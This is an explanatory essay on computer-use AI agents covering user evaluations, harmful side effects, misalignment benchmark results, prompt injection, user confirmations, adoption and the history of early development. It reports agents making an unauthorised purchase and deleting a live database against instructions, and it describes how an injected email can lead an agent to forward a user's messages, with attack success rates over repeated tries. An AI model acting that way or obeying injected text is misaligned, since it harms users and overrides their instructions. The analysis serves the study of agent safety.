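Correctness influenced the votes most. When both agents succeeded, users didn't consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps. They sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request and tried to correct itself. The votes may make the agents look better than they would in real use, because the users were watching a test machine and didn't have to finish the job themselves. Most of the users (821 of the 1,058) were also paid participants who had to come up with a task, so the tasks may differ from what people would delegate at work. All the agents date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably get more tasks right.

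In a smaller study, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), 31 people tried Operator and a rival called Manus on the kinds of task that companies advertise. The participants were generally impressed but ran into serious usability problems. For example, the agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected.

### Harmful side effects

An agent that fails a task can leave the user worse off than before. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator made a purchase the user had not authorised, without first asking for the required confirmation. In another, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. An agent can also send an email to the wrong person, which the user usually can't take back.

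Such incidents don't show how often this happens. Li and colleagues give some idea for business tools, because they sorted failed attempts by their main fault. For Claude Opus 5, the main fault was a wrong change to a record in 2.0% of failures. For the older o3-pro, it was 27.8%. As shares of all attempts, these come to

Claude Opus 5: 33.5% × 2.0% ≈ 0.7%, or about 1 in 150

GPT-5.4: 34.6% × 8.3% ≈ 2.9%, or about 1 in 35

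o3-pro: 80.7% × 27.8% ≈ 22%, or more than 1 in 5

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because each failure has only one label, and an attempt that went wrong mainly because of a failed lookup may also have changed the wrong record. In the customer-service test by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models also broke the rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

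OpenAI has an internal safety benchmark for computer use, made up of tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. The figures below, from the launch of GPT-6 Astra, are rates of misaligned outcomes, so lower is better. *Auto-review* is a safeguard in Codex that can block an agent's action.

| Model | Without auto-review | With auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
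| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review removed about four fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining mistakes may be harder for a reviewer to spot, or the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't tell which. If there were 500, Astra's drop from 2.4% to 1.8% would be a difference of three tasks.

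The announcement also leaves out the grading rules and the severity of the outcomes, so an unwanted purchase might count the same as a misplaced file. It doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the tasks, either. If the company looked for tasks on which Sol had misbehaved, Sol's 22.0% would exaggerate the improvement. To compare companies fairly, OpenAI ran every model in a simple harness without the usual confirmations, but the models' computer tools and their providers' safeguards still differed.

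These rates are not estimates for ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex. Much of that work is probably coding, but the halving is still a more cautious guide to what users will notice than the ninefold drop on the benchmark.

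### Prompt injection

Side effects can also come from prompt injection, as in the attacks on Claude's first computer-use release. These attacks work because an agent receives its user's request and the contents of the screen in the same input and has to work out which parts are commands. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox, and one email might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to another address. If the agent obeys, it acts with all the access the user has given it.

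The blog Superalign cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. Training does make attacks fail more often. OpenAI reports that the share of third-party content attacks its models resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. These figures are for agents in general, not computer use specifically.

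The remaining 0.21% matters because attackers can keep trying. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

The same calculation gives 98% for Sol. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attacks from GPT-Red, the same system it used for this test, so Astra may do worse against attackers who use other methods.

Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much repeated attempts help someone attacking an agent that uses a screen. Superalign reports from the model's system card that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, while attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% after only eight tries, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. The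 same may be true of Astra, in which case the 19% above is too high for some tasks and too low for others. The two companies used different attacks, so comparing their rates can't show which model is safer.

### Asking the user first

The simplest protection is for the agent to ask the user before it does something important, but products differ on this. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT agent requires approval for sensitive operations, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once the user has started it. The index found no published safety evaluations specific to Comet.

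Asking the user to confirm an action can stop a mistake or a prompt injection, but only if the request shows what the agent is about to do. An agent that has misread a price may repeat the wrong price in its request, so it is safer for the harness to show the actual recipient, amount or file.

Every confirmation also takes attention. If an agent asks 20 times during a job and each answer takes 15 seconds, the user spends five minutes on approvals and can't leave the desk. If only one request in 100 is a mistake, the user has to read 99 harmless requests for each one worth stopping, and will be tempted to approve them all without looking. That is a good reason to reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages.

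Auto-review takes over only some of this work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can interrupt legitimate tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops, which could be a problem for a company that runs agents overnight.

Agents tend to ask too few questions about the task itself. *DeskCraft* (2026) tests agents on professional desktop software, and some of its tasks leave out information that the agent can get only by asking. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had their lowest success rates on these tasks. They usually went with their first guess, even though they had a tool for asking questions and were instructed to use it.

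In *Computer Agent Arena*, agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This may partly reflect which agents ask, since Claude Sonnet 4, which Wang and colleagues single out as good at asking, was the top-rated agent anyway. But the result fits the experiment with OSWorld's instructions, where clarifying what the user meant made agents much more consistent.

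Some jobs justify more supervision of an agent than others. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer usually reviews the code before using it. With that kind of review, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant, but it can't safely replace the person.

### Who uses these agents, and whether they save time

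Some of the data on who uses computer-use agents come from Perplexity. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study of Comet which found that people use it mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Comet, like ChatGPT and Claude, is also used more in richer countries. These studies mainly cover American platforms, and there is little evidence on Chinese ones. Evidence on which websites and programs agents gain access to is also limited, though it would help in judging how much harm agents could do.

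OpenAI's Codex is a broader work agent, so its data are only indirect evidence about computer use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that adoption of Codex has been rapid but uneven and varies by job role. The paper treats OpenAI's own staff as a preview of future use because they have no usage limits and share tips. Other organisations also have to deal with permissions, security rules and unfamiliar tools, so OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to what a typical office gets from an agent today.

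Usage figures can't show whether people save time, since someone may use an agent often and spend just as long correcting it. Nor can the speed of the agent alone. A fair measurement would compare people doing similar jobs with and without an agent, and would count the time they spend on instructions, approvals, checks and repairs. If a user does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time with an agent is

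time = instructions + approvals + checking + (1 − *p*) × time by hand

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each job takes four minutes of the user's time: one for instructions, one for approvals and two for checking. If the user redoes failed jobs by hand, a 30-minute job takes them an average of 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 7 minutes, a large saving. A three-minute job takes an average of 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.3 minutes, which is longer than doing it by hand from the start.

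The formula leaves out mistakes the user misses and damage that has to be undone. If 2% of attempts cause damage that takes two hours to repair, that adds an average of 2.4 minutes to each job. The 30-minute job is still well worth delegating, but the six-minute one no longer is, because delegating it would take 4 + 0.6 + 2.4 = 7 minutes.

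## Whether starting early paid off

Starting early helped the field more than it helped the companies that did so. OpenAI's 2016 project gave later researchers a useful test but did little to speed the development of a working system. The work that began once capable language models existed was much more productive, though it gave no company a lasting lead.

People who disagree about this often mean different things by "early":

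- before capable language models existed, as in 2016
- before the models were reliable, as when Anthropic released computer use in 2024
- before customers could depend on the products, which is still partly the case in late 2026

### Before language models

Andrej Karpathy, who led World of Bits, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the project was "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He still likes the goal of building an agent that could do work such as an accountant's. Many researchers at the time were training agents to play games, which he calls a misstep.

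Besides the sparse reward, Karpathy blames the network's lack of good *representations*, the internal patterns in which a network encodes its input. In a network with good representations, "Submit" and "Send" produce similar patterns, so practice with one button helps with the other. The World of Bits agent had to learn both these patterns and how to book a flight from the same rare rewards. A language model acquires good representations in pretraining, which Karpathy thinks has to come before agents.

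Karpathy had reached this view by 2022, two years before Anthropic's release. In an interview transcribed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy*, he said it was time to try again because a GPT model has already learned what a booking is. He said OpenAI and Adept were interested. He thought working from pixels still took too much computing power to be practical, but the next year Shaw and colleagues had a small network that did well using only screenshots, at least on short artificial tasks.

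That experiment also supports his diagnosis, since the network did far worse without pretraining. DeepMind's 2022 agent is a partial exception, because it matched people on MiniWoB++ without a pretrained language model. But it relied on a large number of human demonstrations, and nobody could have collected that many for every program people use.

A better training method probably wouldn't have changed much in 2017 either. Casey Chu guessed that ChatGPT agent used about 100,000 times as much computing power and data as World of Bits. Spread evenly over the eight years between them, that is growth of

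100,000^(1/8) ≈ 4.2 times per year

At that rate, a method that needed only a tenth as much computing power and data would have brought the result forward by

log 10 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years

This is only a rough estimate, because Chu's figure was off the cuff and the growth was surely uneven. But it suggests that most of the wait would have remained even if someone had had a very good idea in 2017.

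The 2016 work produced no lasting product. Its most useful result was MiniWoB. Researchers at Stanford, DeepMind and Google used the original or extended versions to study what limited agents. Later work also combined demonstrations with RL again, using far more data. The boat-racing agent in CoastRunners was an early warning about badly chosen rewards, although researchers would probably have learned that from other games.

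Some of the people stayed with the goal too. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015, before OpenAI had really started, he and his colleagues imagined training one AI end to end on "screen pixels, keyboard, mouse". He thinks computer use has now "crossed the threshold". His persistence helps explain why OpenAI came back to the idea, but it is weak evidence that the first attempt helped, because the method that finally worked started with language.

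Whether OpenAI should have waited is less clear. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes from Karpathy's account that abilities tend to come quickly once the groundwork exists, so waiting may be better when something is extremely hard. But he adds that focused effort can achieve a lot even if it later stalls, and gives Universe as an example.

Waiting would also have made sense only if OpenAI had some idea of what to wait for. Dario Amodei, who worked there at the time, recalls in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that Alec Radford was developing GPT-1 at OpenAI in 2017. The model learned from a narrow range of mostly literary text and didn't generalise well. In late 2016, then, OpenAI had no language model that could have made World of Bits succeed, and little reason to be sure that one was coming. Karpathy's verdict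 is therefore a little harsh on the decision to start early, though it is fair about the result.

### Before the models were reliable

By 2024, the groundwork for computer use existed, and computer use was part of Anthropic's long-range goal. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that year, Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and has every interface available to a person working remotely, including "mouse and keyboard control". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in early 2026.

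Amodei gave a more practical reason in the 2026 interview with Patel, who had asked when AI could match a video editor with six months' experience of the podcast. He said such an AI would have general control of a computer screen and would look through the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people were saying online, and ask the staff questions. He called mastery of the computer "one of the things that's actually blocking deployment". He said Claude's score on OSWorld had risen from about 15% to 65–70%, but that computer use still had to pass "a point of reliability".

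Patel doubted that this was the main obstacle. Some of the work he hires for involves only text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, so a model doesn't need a mouse to do it. He still hires people because a model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and doesn't improve with feedback as an employee would. Amodei answered that coding agents manage without learning on the job because they can read the whole codebase. Patel replied that few other jobs keep such a complete written record.

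The OSWorld 2.0 results give Patel some support, since agents failed more often by losing track of the task than by being unable to click. Computer use seems necessary for many jobs but won't be enough for all of them.

The 2024 release let outsiders attack Anthropic's product, and they found prompt injections almost at once. Anthropic now automatically scans the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it runs, for signs of such attacks, according to its *Put Claude to work on your computer*. Experience from the beta may have contributed to this defence, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

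Anthropic's early release did not give it a lasting lead. Within three months, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored well above Claude on OSWorld. Adept had started two years before Anthropic's release, and by July 2024 Amazon was hiring its leaders and staff, as *Claude Controls Computers* notes. In 2026, Yutori's small model came close to the large labs' scores.

Latecomers could measure their models on OSWorld, use published recordings and methods, and train small models on the output of large ones, advantages that the pioneers lacked. The early work therefore lowered development costs for everyone, including competitors who hadn't funded it.

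### Would general progress have been enough?

Perhaps models with better vision and reasoning would have learned to use computers anyway. Amodei's remark that Claude needed little extra training supports this. Brockman made a related argument in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz in the spring of 2026. He said that a better pretrained model makes every later stage of training easier because it learns faster and makes fewer mistakes while it practises. Kim and colleagues had also got GPT-3.5 to do many small web tasks with no further training.

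On real desktop software, however, models without special training did badly. In 2024, Amodei said that earlier models succeeded about 6% of the time on some benchmarks, and the new Claude 14% or 22% (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He didn't name the test, but the figures for the new Claude match its scores on OSWorld. The table lists this comparison with three from OSWorld and its revised version.

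| Comparison | Without the extra work | With it | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 6% | 14–22% | The models and possibly the step limit |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and a smaller OpenCUA model | 3.9% | 23.0% | Model size |
| A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after training on simulated computers | 33.2% | 49.2% | Nothing known |
| OpenAI's o3, alone and with a small grounding model | 23.0% | 51.0% | A second model found where to click |

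The 35-billion-parameter model gives the cleanest comparison because the same model was tested before and after. But it could already do a third of the tasks at the start, so its earlier training may have included screen tasks. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to rule that out.

The o3 result is more revealing because it suggests that strong general reasoning did not ensure accurate clicking. The model was one of OpenAI's strongest at reasoning in 2025, but it failed more than three quarters of the tasks when it didn't have a small model to show it where to click. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did far worse than Claude 4 Sonnet by clicking alone.

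Some dedicated work was therefore necessary, but a small amount could be enough once the underlying model was good. The 35-billion-parameter model made its gain with only a few hundred demonstrations and practice tasks. Working out what to do took longer. Chu's team, for example, needed two or three years before it could start RL.

If no lab had worked on computer use early, agents would probably have relied more on code and APIs, and models would have learned to click accurately later. The delay seems more likely to have been a few years than a decade, because labs that started late caught up quickly. A proper test would require a leading model that had never trained on screens, and nobody has published such a test.

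Amodei's view of training also makes it harder to say whether starting early paid off. Patel asked him why companies build practice environments for programs such as Excel and Slack if models will soon learn new software on the job. Amodei said the aim was for models to generalise. GPT-2 generalised better than GPT-1 because it learned from a broad sample of the web, and he expects the same from a broad range of RL tasks. If he's right, practice in Excel is part of general progress and can't be separated from it. The evidence is mixed so far. Training on SoftwareGym's generated programs helped with OSWorld's real ones, but the small model in Gym-Anything improved only slightly on programs it hadn't practised on.

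### What the companies hoped to sell

OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2016 and gave mostly research reasons for Universe. By 2023, the leading labs needed a lot of money. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries, according to a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained and Slashdot summarised. The deck described a model called "Claude-Next" that would be ten times as capable as the best AI of the time. AIwire (2023) reported that it would cost a billion dollars to develop.

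In the deck, Anthropic also described virtual assistants that could answer email and do research. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. These are strong reasons to build office agents quickly. They may also have led Anthropic to computer use, but this is an inference.

The link is more direct for OpenAI. In February 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts AI Battleground to Software That Operates Devices, Automates Tasks* reported that the company was developing an agent that would take over a customer's device. The agent would copy data from a document into a spreadsheet, for example, or fill out expense reports and enter them in accounting software. *OpenAI's Next Act?* describes this as one of two systems, the other being for web tasks. Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024)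 gives collecting public data about a set of companies and booking flights as examples of those web tasks.

Business Insider's *How OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT a 'supersmart' assistant* (2024) says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted to turn ChatGPT into a "supersmart personal assistant for work". The Information wrote that OpenAI was hurrying because rivals such as Google were catching up. That motive was the reporters' interpretation, and the article's opening doesn't attribute it to anyone at OpenAI.

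The report appeared eight months before Anthropic's beta, so OpenAI did not begin this work in response to the beta. OpenAI released Operator almost a year after the report.

A decision in 2026 is better evidence of how much OpenAI valued agents, because it meant giving up another product. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company didn't have enough computing power for everything it wanted to do, so it stopped offering video generation and prioritized a personal assistant and an AI that carries out difficult tasks. It also planned a single app that would combine chat, coding and a browser the AI could operate. Brockman explained the choice mainly by how useful these products would be. He also mentioned the need to sustain the business, but didn't say how much revenue OpenAI expected from computer use.

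### Before customers could depend on it

Selling computer use early gave the labs customers to learn from. Digital Trends lists Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company as early adopters of Claude's computer use feature. These are technology companies with engineers who can notice and work around a model's mistakes, so their interest didn't mean an ordinary office could rely on the feature.

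A year after that launch, Karpathy still thought agents were far from able to replace an employee or intern. He listed computer use among the things they couldn't do, and expected fixing all their shortcomings to take about a decade. For short tasks, this soon looked too pessimistic, since GPT-5.4 passed OSWorld's human baseline five months after his forecast. But he was talking about whole jobs, and the best models still fail more than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

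Companies were slow to see benefits from agents in general. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported in January that AI labs were racing to sell agents while data still showed customers struggling to get more productive. That March, Anthropic described computer use as "still early" compared with Claude's coding.

OpenAI was more confident by September. At a product launch, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company had gone from "aspirationally training for computer use" to providing real value every day, according to Forlini. She gave no measurements. Users' impressions can be wrong too. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI, although their output had fallen by about 20%. The study was about coding with older models, but the same mistake is easy to make with an agent whose work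 needs checking.

Some of the delay has little to do with the models. Brockman told Kantrowitz that companies still needed ways to give agents login credentials and keep audit trails, or records of what an agent has done. He also admitted that OpenAI had neglected the "last mile of usability". For example, its coding models did very well in programming competitions but had no exposure to the messy code that companies use.

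Amodei said that large companies adopt a new tool many months after start-ups do because they have to put it through legal, security and compliance checks, and their leaders have to explain the purchase to the managers below them.

The best commercial argument for selling early is probably that customers who start their checks while the model is mediocre can be ready when a good one arrives. Until then, though, they pay for the agent and for the time their staff spend correcting it.

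Sales figures don't settle whether the strategy has paid off. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to $9–10 billion in 2025. But he didn't say how much of it came from computer use, and he explained the company's fast adoption by pointing to its coding agent, Claude Code.
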